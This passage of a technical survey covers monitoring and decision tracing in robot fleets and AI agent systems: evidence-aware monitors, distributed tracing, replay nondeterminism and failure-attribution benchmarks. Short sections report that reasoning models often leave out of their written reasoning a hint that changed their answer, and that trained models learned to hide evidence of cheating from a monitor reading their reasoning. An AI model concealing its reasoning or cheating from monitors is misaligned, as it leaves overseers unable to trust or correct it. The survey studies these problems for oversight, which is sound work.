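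The same mission contained two other violations. The robots' combined radio transmissions exceeded the fleet's limit, although each robot stayed within its own limit, and one robot entered a restricted zone without authorization from command. The researchers ran the mission three times, once without faults, once with one relevant report dropped, and once with one robot jammed, which gave nine cases, one for each violation in each run.

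| Monitoring | No fault | One report dropped | One robot jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local monitors only | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 detected | 9 |
| Ordinary central monitor | 3 detected | 2 detected | 1 detected | 3 |
| Evidence-aware monitor | 3 detected | 2 detected, 1 unknown | 1 detected, 2 unknown | 0 |

The evidence-aware monitor and the ordinary central one both detected six of the nine violations. In the other three cases, the central monitor reported that all was well, while the evidence-aware one returned "unknown". The local monitors' nine false all-clears follow from the scoring, since these monitors cannot express fleet-wide rules and the researchers counted "every robot complies" as an all-clear for the mission.

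Tests that removed either the check for gaps in the numbers or the monitor's own clock showed that neither can replace the other. Without the gap check, the monitor gave one false all-clear when a report was dropped and none when a robot was jammed. Without the clock, it gave no false all-clears when a report was dropped and two when a robot was jammed.

The researchers repeated the test with three other kinds of fleet-wide rule: a limit on total data sent, a limit on the number of robots in a zone, and a prohibited sequence of steps. Across all four missions, the central monitor gave nine false all-clears and the evidence-aware monitor gave none. On a harmless mission with the same faults, missing reports caused "unknown" verdicts but no false alarms.

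The sensor-network study by Kekatos and colleagues used a wider range of faults, including crashes, reordering and overload. A monitor reading a shared log file missed six of seven violations and gave a false all-clear for each. With all the protections in place, the monitor detected all seven. Removing any one of the protections against crashes, reordering or overload caused one miss, which the monitor flagged as "unknown". Only removing the clock caused false all-clears. There were two, because no other mechanism could detect that reports were missing. The researchers designed each fault to affect at most one violation, so these figures show what each mechanism does, not how often such failures occur in practice.

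The overload test also exposed a dangerous default setting. When the message store was full, the store deleted the oldest reports to make room for new ones and lost 1,000 of 2,000 without returning an error. With the opposite setting, it refused 1,000 new reports and returned an error to the sender for each one.

### What the evidence costs

In the November paper, Kekatos and colleagues measured how much data each robot must send in each reporting window. The summary, which contains the beacon and the highest sequence number, takes 24 bytes. With four events per window, the summary and all the event reports together take 364 bytes. Their table covers runs without faults, runs with a dropped report and runs with a jammed robot.

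| Data sent | Bytes per robot per window | False all-clears | Unknown verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events and the summary | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| Half the events and the summary | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| Summary only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| All events, no summary | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Omitting the summary saves less than 7% of the data and causes 25 false all-clears. The dropped report was the robot's last, so the monitor had no later number from which to detect the gap, and without beacons the jammed robot's silence looked normal. Omitting events instead keeps the monitor sound but makes it useless, since even with half the events it never reached a definite verdict. In busier systems, the summary makes up a smaller share of the data. At 16 events per window, the summary still took 24 bytes, while the events took 1,312.

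### When a coordinator is destroyed

In these fleets, robots send their reports to a nearby coordinator, which forwards them to the monitor. The coordinator may also be a robot, and an accident could destroy it and any reports it has not yet forwarded.

If the coordinator assigns the sequence numbers, the monitor may be unable to detect reports lost when the coordinator is destroyed. Suppose the coordinator has received eight reports and forwarded five when it is destroyed, and its successor starts a new sequence at 1. The monitor then has an unbroken sequence from 1 to 5 and another starting at 1, with no sign of the other three reports.

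Kekatos and colleagues simulated the destruction of a coordinator at six different times. When coordinators numbered the reports and robots deleted their copies after delivery, the monitor gave false all-clears for 22 time steps, until the end of the mission. When robots numbered their own reports, the false all-clears lasted 7 steps, until the affected robot's next report revealed the gap. This disproved an earlier version of the theory, which had treated robots' own numbers as sufficient. Only dating the verdict to the last moment with complete evidence removed the false all-clears in all six runs, and the verdicts were then 4.3 steps old on average.

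The robots can recover the lost reports only if they also keep each report until the monitor itself confirms it. They can then resend it through the new coordinator, and with this precaution the monitor reached a definite verdict in all six runs. When the robots instead deleted each report as soon as the coordinator confirmed receipt, no copy of the destroyed reports remained, and the monitor could not settle the verdict in any of the six.

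The researchers repeated the test with real messaging software by killing the coordinator's process. The version with dated verdicts again gave no false all-clears, while the other versions gave them in four to six of the six runs.

### Honest robots and simulated missions

The guarantees assume that robots report truthfully. A robot that suppresses an event before numbering it leaves no gap in the numbering. The same assumption applies to the gateways that relay reports in the sensor-network study, where the monitor can detect a gateway that goes silent but not one that misreports. Tamper-evident records could expose some of this suppression.

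An independent measurement can also help. In one test from the mission study, the robots reported sending 800 bytes in total, below the fleet's limit of 900, but they had sent 1,200. A monitor that relied on their reports found no violation. A separate radio sensor measured the true total and exposed the discrepancy. When the researchers jammed that sensor, the verdict became "unknown".

The experiments are also small. The main fleet had four robots, and the November tests of departures, coordinator loss and bandwidth used simulated timing. In the mission study, checking 1,000 robots took 1.2 ms, but this was only computing time on generated data, so it is weak evidence of how a radio network with 1,000 robots would perform. The reference verdicts came from running the monitor's own rule code on the complete record, so the tests show whether missing reports corrupt a verdict but not whether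 a rule is badly written.

### How useful is "unknown"?

With full reporting, the monitor returned "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks, or 38%. Two of the three runs contained deliberate faults, so this rate is not an estimate for normal operation. But it does show that a sound monitor can often fail to reach a definite verdict when communication is poor. Anyone who can jam a single robot can keep fleet-wide verdicts at "unknown" for as long as the jamming lasts.

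The value of an "unknown" verdict depends on whether operators can act on it safely. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of a commander who learns that the monitor cannot currently certify a sector and can therefore wait or send another robot. At the junction, the dispatcher can withhold the next grant until the missing report arrives, usually a delay of a few seconds. An aircraft on final approach may have no equally safe way to wait. If "unknown" appears so often that operators begin to treat it as "no violation", the verdict no longer prevents false all-clears.

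An old verdict can still be useful when combined with physical limits. Suppose the monitor's evidence is complete up to 14.0 s, when C was 20 m from the junction. At a maximum speed of 1 m/s, C cannot arrive before 34.0 s, so the dispatcher can safely let another robot cross before then. If C was 2 m away, the dispatcher has to wait.

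## Following one decision across components

A monitor can report that robots A and B were in the junction together, but to find out why A stopped there, an engineer has to follow one decision backward from the wheel controller to the planner, the detector and the sensors. A decision trace is the linked record of the inputs, intermediate results and outputs that led to one action. The standard methods for producing these traces come from web services, where a single request can pass through thousands of machines.

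### Identifiers and spans

In distributed tracing, the first component that handles a request generates a random number as the request identifier, and every component passes it on with any work it gives to another. Each component also records a span, which has a start time, an end time, its own span identifier and that of its parent, the span that caused it. Spans with the same request identifier form a tree, and the span without a parent is the root. Engineers call this tree a trace, but it is narrower than an execution trace because it covers one request, not everything the system did.

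Suppose robot A asks the dispatcher for permission to enter the junction, and the dispatcher looks up the live grants in a database on its own computer:

| Span | Parent | Component | Work | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | robot A | ask for entry | 9.90 s | 9.98 s |
| 2 | 1 | dispatcher | decide on the request | 10.12 s | 10.16 s |
| 3 | 2 | database | look up live grants | 10.13 s | 10.15 s |

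According to these timestamps, the dispatcher began work 0.14 s after A had received its answer, so the two clocks must disagree. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) handles this by using the fact that a message leaves its sender before it reaches its receiver. The dispatcher's work must therefore fit between 9.90 and 9.98 s on A's clock, so the dispatcher's clock must be between 0.18 and 0.22 s ahead. This range is much narrower than the general skew bound of 0.5 s in the earlier examples.

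Google's engineers built Dapper because they often could not tell which service was slowing down a web search. A search could involve thousands of machines, and a different team maintained each service. Almost all of Google's programs used the same libraries for remote calls and for scheduling work, so Dapper's engineers put the tracing code in those libraries. The core was under 1,000 lines of C++, and most programs needed no changes. The alternative is to infer from timing which messages belong together, much as AgentSight matches an agent's actions to a recent model response. This requires no changes to any program, but it is less precise and needs more data.

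Developers mainly used Dapper to find delays, but it also helped them check system-wide properties. One team discovered queries going to the master database that a copy could have answered using fewer resources. Traces could also reveal whether programs with sensitive data were communicating with unauthorized components. These checks came after the fact, though. The median record took less than 15 seconds to reach the central store, but about a quarter of the time, the slowest 2% could take many hours.

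### Trace Context and OpenTelemetry

Google could rely on shared libraries because it controlled the software. Components from different suppliers need a common format for the identifier, and W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines one for web requests. Each request carries a short line of text with four fields:

- **Version:** the version of the format.
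- **Trace identifier:** 32 hexadecimal digits, the same throughout the trace.
- **Parent identifier:** 16 hexadecimal digits for the sender's current span.
- **Flags:** eight bits, of which only one has a meaning so far. It indicates whether the sender may have recorded the request.

A tracing component that receives this line keeps the trace identifier and replaces the parent identifier with its own span identifier before it sends requests to other components. W3C also has an editor's draft of a later version, *Trace Context Level 3*.

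The standard covers how components pass on the identifier, but not what they record about their work. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies tracing software, defines common names for the contents of spans and calls them semantic conventions. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines these names for software agents. The span for a call to an agent can include the agent's name and version, the model the caller requested, the model that answered, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. It includes the text of prompts and answers only if the operator opts in.

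These agent conventions were still unfinished in late 2026. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, found no widely adopted conventions for tracing agents. Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository so that the responsible group could work at its own pace, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the new repository still labeled them "Development" and had no official release as of August 21. The conventions also cover calls made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, so a trace can continue from the agent into the tool's server if both sides support this.

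Suppliers are already adopting OpenTelemetry's format before it is final. In October, Anthropic started a public beta that exports traces of Claude-based agents in this format (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). Adding such tracing to each new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work.

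Changes to the conventions can disable a monitor, just as renaming the junction's entry event would. Release 1.37, for example, replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". Old and new records will probably coexist for some time, since the program of Observability Summit North America (2026) described real-world adoption as uneven.

### Where a decision trace breaks

If a component drops the identifier, the next component starts a new trace under the W3C standard, so one decision becomes two traces that each look complete. Among Google's thousands of applications, 73 needed extra code to pass the identifier on correctly, and a few others used communication methods that Dapper did not support. Engineers can detect some of these breaks by listing the components that are allowed to start a trace and looking for traces that start elsewhere. For example, Robot A's wheel controller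 acts only on commands, so a trace that begins there must have lost its earlier part.

Queues separate a request from the work it causes. If delivery jobs wait in a queue, each job has to carry the identifier, as the monitoring company Dash0 points out. According to Datadog's August issue, OpenTelemetry's conventions now define separate spans for creating, sending, receiving, processing and settling a queued message, which makes the waiting time easier to measure.

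Batching causes a different error. Suppose the dispatcher decides on requests from A, B and C together. Each Dapper trace has a single identifier, so the whole batch would appear in one robot's trace, and the other two traces would contain no decision. Sigelman and colleagues list this among Dapper's limitations, along with requests that are slow only because others were ahead of them in a queue.

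Sampling deliberately omits most traces. On a web search cluster, tracing every request increased the average response time by 16.3%, while tracing one request in 1,024 made no measurable difference. A small sample is enough to find delays in a busy service because any notable pattern recurs thousands of times. It is almost useless for explaining a particular accident, because the chance that its trace was recorded is about 0.1%. Components also have to keep the same requests, or every trace will have missing parts. Dapper's collectors therefore discard data by trace identifier, which all spans in a trace share.

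Another method decides whether to keep a trace only after the trace is complete. Datadog describes an example that keeps traces with errors, traces of slow requests and a random share of the rest, which reduces the exported volume by about 98%. But an agent can send money to the wrong payee quickly and without any error message. That trace would be among those sampled at random, so it would probably be discarded.

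Caches hide where a value came from. If A's planner reuses a route it computed for an earlier delivery, the trace of the current delivery shows only that the planner read a stored route. The map and obstacles that determined the route are in the earlier trace. To link the two traces, the planner has to store the earlier trace's identifier with the route.

Another organization may break the trace deliberately. W3C allows a service to start a new trace so that outsiders cannot link its requests to each other. It also warns that attackers could forge identifiers, or overload a service by marking every request for recording, so a receiver may ignore the recording flag. If the building's owner runs the dispatcher and a delivery firm runs the robots, each may have only half of the trace. If both recorded the number of each grant, an investigator could match the halves. Even a connected trace may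 be incomplete. The cloud company Cloudflare warns that its agent traces can lose data and that it may cut off long contents, according to InfoQ's *OpenTelemetry Content*.

### One braking command as a graph

Distributed tracing is designed to follow a request through the components that handle it. A robot's sensors, however, produce data continuously without any request, and its planner combines the latest data from each. A command therefore depends on many inputs, each of which can also affect other commands, so the record of a decision is a graph.

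A is moving at 0.8 m/s before it stops in the junction. Its detector compares three successive camera frames to distinguish a moving person from a fixed object, then publishes a list of obstacles. Each sweep of the lidar, which measures distances with a laser, takes 0.1 s. The planner runs every 0.1 s and uses the latest data it has. All times in the table are on the same clock.

| Record | Time | Made from | Age when A brakes |
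|---|---|---|---|
| Camera frame 1 | 11.70 s | camera | 0.34 s |
| Camera frame 2 | 11.80 s | camera | 0.24 s |
| Camera frame 3 | 11.90 s | camera | 0.14 s |
| Lidar sweep | 11.85–11.95 s | lidar | 0.09–0.19 s |
| Floor map | start of the shift | survey | 2 hours |
| Obstacle list | 12.00 s | frames 1, 2 and 3 | 0.04 s |
| Wheel speed | 12.01 s | wheel sensor | 0.03 s |
| Brake command | 12.04 s | obstacle list, lidar sweep, wheel speed, map | 0 s |

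The obstacle list was only 0.04 s old when the planner issued the command, but the oldest frame behind it was 0.34 s old. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost half a meter in that time. An engineer who checks only the timestamp on the list would miss this. To find the true age, the engineer has to follow the graph back to the sensor readings:

age of the oldest reading = t_command − min(t₁, t₂, ..., tₙ) = 12.04 − 11.70 = 0.34 s,

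where t₁ to tₙ are the capture times of all the sensor readings on which the command depends. The formula leaves out the map, because a two-hour-old map is a problem only if someone has moved the racks since.

The graph also shows what happened in the 0.14 s between the newest frame and the command. The detector took 0.10 s, the finished list waited 0.03 s for the planner's next run, and the planner took 0.01 s. A faster planner could therefore save at most 0.01 s, whereas starting the planner as soon as a list arrives would save 0.03 s.

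A tree cannot represent this decision, because the brake command has four direct inputs and a span has only one parent. Each frame also contributes to three successive obstacle lists, so it belongs to several decisions. OpenTelemetry partly solves this by letting a span link to other spans, even in other traces. But links make sampling more damaging. If every frame and every sweep starts its own trace, and the system keeps each trace with a probability of one in ten, the chance that it keeps all three frames and the sweep is one in 10,000.

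### Tracing messages through ROS 2

Message-flow analysis reconstructs the graph from recordings, so programs do not need to pass an identifier along. On ROS 2, it can use the tracepoints from Bédard and colleagues' framework, which record when a program publishes a message, when another program receives it, and when the function that handles it starts and ends. The analysis matches each publication with its receipts and links two messages if a function publishes one while handling the other.

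This rule finds only part of A's graph. The arrival of frame 3 triggers the detector, so the analysis links the obstacle list to frame 3 but misses the two earlier frames that the detector kept in memory. A timer starts the planner rather than a message, so the rule finds no inputs to the brake command. A developer has to add annotations that declare which stored messages the planner uses. Even then, the graph shows only that the planner used the lidar sweep, not whether A would have braked without it.

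Recording takes little time. Bédard and colleagues measured 158 nanoseconds per tracepoint, so a chain of ten tracepoints adds about 1.6 microseconds to a decision that took 0.14 s. Creating a span in Dapper took a similar time, 176 to 204 nanoseconds, but tracing every search slowed the cluster noticeably. Sigelman and colleagues report that writing log files can noticeably affect busy programs. Engineers should therefore measure the overhead of the whole recording on the robot, including storage, and not just multiply the time for one tracepoint by the number of tracepoints.

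To explain a delay, engineers often need the operating system's events as well as messages. Bédard and colleagues needed them to find that a late timer in their driving program had been waiting for a free processor. Messages alone would have shown only that the program ran late. If A's planner had the same problem, its graph would show a longer gap between the obstacle list and the start of planning, but not its cause. Dapper had this limitation because its designers found it difficult to connect kernel events to individual requests.

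### What a decision record must hold

The graph identifies the records behind a command, but a later reader also needs their contents. The same six items apply to a braking robot and to an agent that pays an invoice:

| Item | Robot A brakes | An agent pays an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | frames, lidar sweep, wheel speed and map, with capture times | user's request, invoice, earlier tool results |
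| Versions | detector model, planner software | agent software, model that answered |
| Configuration | speed limit, required distance from people | instructions, temperature, available tools |
| Authority | standing rule to stop for people; grant to be in the junction | who approved the payment, and up to what amount |
| Output | brake command at 12.04 s | transfer request with payee and amount |
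| Effect | wheels at rest from 12.85 s | bank's confirmation |

Ordinary tracing tends to omit the inputs. Dapper recorded the names of remote calls but not their contents, and OpenTelemetry makes recording the text of an agent's messages optional. Both choices protect private data, and engineers rarely need the contents to find a delay. But a reader who knows only that the agent opened an invoice cannot tell whether the invoice contained a hidden instruction. One compromise is to store the contents separately under stricter access and put a reference and a checksum in the trace, so that a reader can detect later changes to the contents.

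Running the agent again does not replace a stored record. A caller can set a random seed, but according to OpenTelemetry, reusing the seed only makes the same result more likely. The rerun also needs the same model version, which a record of the request alone may not identify. In OpenTelemetry's examples, the caller requests "gpt-4" but the model that responds is "gpt-4-0613".

Authority is the item most likely to be missing from the record. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* notes that the conventions identify which agent software ran, but not who authorized it to act or under what limits. An auditor needs that information, even though a developer can find a bug without it. A's record needs to include two separate authorities, the safety rule that justified the stop and the dispatcher's grant that allowed A to be in the junction until 15.0 s. Without the grant's expiry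 time, a reader could not tell that A was still in the junction after its permission had ended.

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes that warehouse robots record the alternatives they considered along with each decision. In one simulated case, the robot detected a worker 1.5 m away, estimated the collision risk at 0.70 and stopped. The record listed the steps from the lidar scan to the stop command and included the distance, 2 m or more, at which the robot would have slowed down instead. This threshold helps an investigator judge whether a small measurement error could have changed the outcome. Each record also includes the difference between the intended and the actual movement.

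Temel estimates that each decision's record takes 2 to 5 kilobytes. At ten decisions a second, that is 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes per robot per day. A record this small can't hold typical camera images, which a reader would need to check whether the detector was right.

Temel reports that 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions were reconstructable, but also reports 23 failures, which would make the share 95.4%. Temel set the simulation to cut off 2% of the written reasons and, in 2.5% of cases, to run out of time before listing what would have changed the decision, so the result largely reflects those chosen failure rates. The score also measures only whether the log contains an action, its alternatives and a reason, not whether the reason is correct. If the detector mistakes a cardboard figure for a person, a complete record can still give "person ahead" as the reason for the stop, without showing how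 the network produced that classification.

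## Why decisions of learned components are hard to trace

If robot A stops for a cardboard figure, a complete log shows that the detector made the mistake and which frames it received, but not why the detector erred. Logging more inputs and outputs of the same kind would not reveal the reason.

### No line of code to blame

If A's planner stops for the wrong obstacle, an engineer can usually find the rule responsible, for example a line that compares a distance with 2 m. That line implements a requirement, and changing it changes the behavior. The detector's code has no such line for recognizing people. It multiplies and adds image values using millions of weights from training, and it runs the same instructions whether the image shows a person, a rack or a cardboard figure. A wrong detection results from the combined effect of these weights, which also produce the correct detections. Safety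 engineers normally link each requirement to the code that implements it, but they can link a requirement for a neural network only to the network as a whole.

### The right answer is often unknown

To judge whether a detection is correct, an engineer needs the true label, "person" or "no person". People label the training data, but usually not the data the system receives during operation. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) report that engineers often use drift, a change in the statistics of a model's inputs or outputs, as a substitute for these labels.

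Drift does not prove that anything is wrong. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, describe a shopping site with a model that predicts which customers will leave. A sudden drop in visits from younger users triggers an alert. A campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily shifted the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the input. The alert is the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to consult campaign dates, error logs and market news.

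A component's own actions can also hide whether its prediction was correct. If A stops because it predicts a collision and no collision follows, either the stop prevented one or there was never any danger. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in business software, based on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners. Some teams make predictions for a small share of cases without acting on them, then observe what happens. Others could not do this because of regulation or business risk. It would be too dangerous to test a robot's predictions of collisions with pedestrians this way.

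### Replay may produce a different decision

The obvious experiment is to run the component again on the recorded input. With language models, this often gives a different output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score zᵢ for every candidate token and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. A program then draws a token at random. If only two candidates matter, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9, then at T = 1 it picks the first 52% of the time and the second 48%. At temperature zero the program always takes the token with the highest score, so a replay should match exactly. In practice it often does not.

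The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the sum. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the batch, the requests that a server processes together. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and every later token is then based on different text.

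Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Its researchers sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 1,000 responses, 80 of them distinct. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After they rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time to generate 1,000 short texts from 26 to 42 seconds.

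A stored output shows what the component produced, so exact replay is mainly useful for experiments. With exact replay, an engineer can delete one sentence from an invoice, run the agent again and attribute any change in the payment to that sentence. Without it, the engineer has to run each version many times and compare how often each result occurs. A's detector is easier to replay than a hosted language model because its developers control the hardware and can keep the batch size fixed.

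### What changes or disappears before the inquiry

A replay needs the same model version, instructions and data as the original run, and for agents this can include the state of the outside world. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025), experts examined failed runs of web-browsing agents. They had to open the websites themselves to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. If a page has changed since the run and the log does not contain its text, nobody can tell which happened.

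Changes in data processing can also make decisions hard to trace. In a focus group held by Leest and colleagues, a practitioner recalled a filter that had excluded a quarter of the data, which the team noticed only after a few months. To explain a decision from that period, an investigator would need to know which versions of both the filter and the model were in use. Another team's model had retrained itself on a temporary event and performed worse after it ended. That team recorded its configuration versions but did not automatically compare them with the alerts, so nobody traced a sharp change in the output to the new configuration.

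Engineers could answer many questions about A's detector from raw sensor data, but there is too much of it to keep. The simulated self-driving workload in Yu and colleagues' network tests produces about 830 megabits per second, or roughly 370 gigabytes an hour and 9 terabytes a day. Temel's decision records are thousands of times smaller, but a fleet of 100,000 robots would accumulate more than 30 petabytes of them in six months. Temel projects that compression could reduce this to 2 to 5 petabytes but has not tested it at that scale.

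Temel also proposes keeping full detail for 24 hours, and after that only for flagged decisions, with summaries of the rest. This loses the full record of mistakes that nobody notices, such as failing to detect a person who then steps aside in time. Tracing that keeps mainly the traces with errors has the same problem.

### Feature attributions and internal activations

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. LIME, a widely used method, hides parts of an image, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. For the cardboard figure, it might highlight the head and shoulders, which would rule out some explanations, such as a reaction to the floor markings. But it would highlight much the same areas for a real person, so the highlights don't explain why the network failed to tell the two apart.

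Some attribution methods produce plausible images that barely depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, and the highlights from some methods hardly changed. Temel points out that these methods also explain only one output at a time, whereas an incident usually involves a sequence of decisions that depend on each other.

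Engineers with access to the network can also examine its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the logs of failed agent runs and asked which step had caused the failure. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the step from the model's activations. For one small model, Qwen 7B, the activations contained information that was missing from its answers. On the shorter logs, the model named the right step at most 14% of the time, while a probe on its activations found the right step 48% of the time.

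A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model used it. Zheng and colleagues fed the internal signal into the parts of the network that produce the answer, which raised the accuracy of Qwen 7B's own answers to 30%. This makes it more credible that the information is usable, but it doesn't explain the model's original answer. The tests were small, with percentages based on 63 short logs and 28 long ones.

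Activations also lack readable labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) split the activations of several models into thousands of separate features and found almost none that were active in failing steps but inactive in successful ones. The best single feature separated failed from successful runs with a score of 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.64 to 0.80 for all the activations together, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An unusual pattern can therefore serve as a warning without giving an investigator a reason for the failure.

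### Does a model's written reasoning reflect its decision?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this explanation can be fluent and relevant and still leave out what changed the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had influenced it, and a faithful account would say so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These are old models and the hints were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to newer systems.

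Training can make a learned component's decisions harder to trace. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) cites research in which models learned to hide evidence of cheating after being trained against a monitor that read their reasoning.

An agent's written reasoning can help to locate an error even if it is incomplete. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested how well three language models could find errors in logs of a text-game agent. Other researchers had planted one error in each run. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's written reasoning from the logs, the models' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points.

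Many of an agent's statements can also be checked against the record. In one of Sanayei and colleagues' examples, an agent says it has updated a spending report. The saved report puts spending at Amazon at $1,147, but the account data in the log add up to $1,832.48. In their system, Sauron, one component proposes such claims and another compares each claim with its source. They tested it on 2,586 human judgments about 100 personal-assistant tasks, using the F1 score, which reflects both missed failures and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron scored 0.96, and a judge that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65. Such checks can establish which account the agent consulted and whether it copied the total correctly, but not why it chose that account, because the log has no independent record of a motive to compare with the stated one.

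### Who&When: finding the step that caused a failure

Teams of software agents do much of their work in text, so their logs are unusually complete. Zhang and colleagues used them to test whether a language model can find the cause of a failure. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems. For each, experts named the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success:

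t* = min { t : the run succeeds if step t is corrected }.

Labelling the failures took three experts about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The best automatic methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in 14.2%. On the longer runs, which came from a hand-designed system, the best method found only 8.8% of the steps. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that always naming the last step would have been right 12% of the time.

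Scores rose considerably in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first builds a graph of which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forward and backward. In one run, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooks a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gives the wrong count. DeFA correctly identifies step 16 as the source of the error.

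| Test on Who&When | Right agent | Right step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| All runs, GLM-5.2 reads the whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | Deng and colleagues |
| All runs, GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| Shorter runs, GPT-5.6 Terra prompted directly | 65.1% | 52.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Longer runs, Opus 4.8 prompted directly | 78.6% | 39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |

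The second and third rows use the same language model, so the gain in step accuracy between them comes from the method. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces handoffs between agents, and values that recur in several steps, back to their origin. It found the exact step more often than ten other methods and processed 66 to 90% less text than the most accurate of them in each test. The comparison did not include DeFA.

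Long runs remain difficult. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the best result on software tasks of about 120 steps was 24.4%, achieved by the paper's own method.

### High scores without real checking

Who&When Pro, a larger successor, avoids much of the expert labor by planting an error at a known step. DeFA found the planted step in 80.3% of 300 text runs. However, Xu and Gao found that in the benchmark's text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning gives the right answer 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost perfectly, then lost 31 to 99 points when later steps also contained reasoning. Models without such training lost at most 9 points. The flaw therefore doesn't invalidate DeFA's result, which came from general-purpose models and a wider mix of systems. Still, a high score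 on planted errors is weaker evidence than the same score on natural ones. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces a benchmark of natural failures, mixed with runs that contain no error.

A locator can also fail on an unfamiliar system. *RecordRoute* (2026) describes one that found 82% of faulty steps in new kinds of task. On logs from agent frameworks missing from its training data, it found 49.0%, slightly less than the 49.4% it would have found by always naming the last step.

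Some failures contain no faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failures of customer-service agents, testing after each action whether the correct actions could still achieve the goal. The agent had made the goal unreachable in only 66 failures, or 11%. In the rest, it had stopped too early. The 11% figure depends heavily on the task, and in one set of telecom cases it was 87%. The junction accident is also hard to trace to a single step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the step where an error began from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. At the junction, refusing B's grant would have prevented the overlap, but the error began before the shift, when somebody assumed that five seconds is long enough to cross.

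Finding the step where a run went wrong only partly explains the failure. On Who&When Pro, DeFA identified the right kind of error in 41.0% of runs, about half as often as it found the right step. Even a correct label, such as "hallucination", does not explain why the model made the error.

### TRAIL: finding every error in a trace

Who&When requires methods to identify one decisive error per run, but a run can contain several. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 agent traces in OpenTelemetry's format, and experts marked 841 errors in them. A method has to name both the span and the type of each error. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

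Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, report much higher scores for a system from their company, Deepchecks. When GPT-5.4 read each trace in one piece, 14.6% of the errors it reported on web-research tasks and 1.4% of those on software tasks were correct in both place and type. With their system, which uses the same model to judge each span separately and then the trace as a whole, the figures were 61.6% and 63.8%. If anything, the comparison slightly favors the single reading, because it left out traces too long for the model, including 23% of the software traces.

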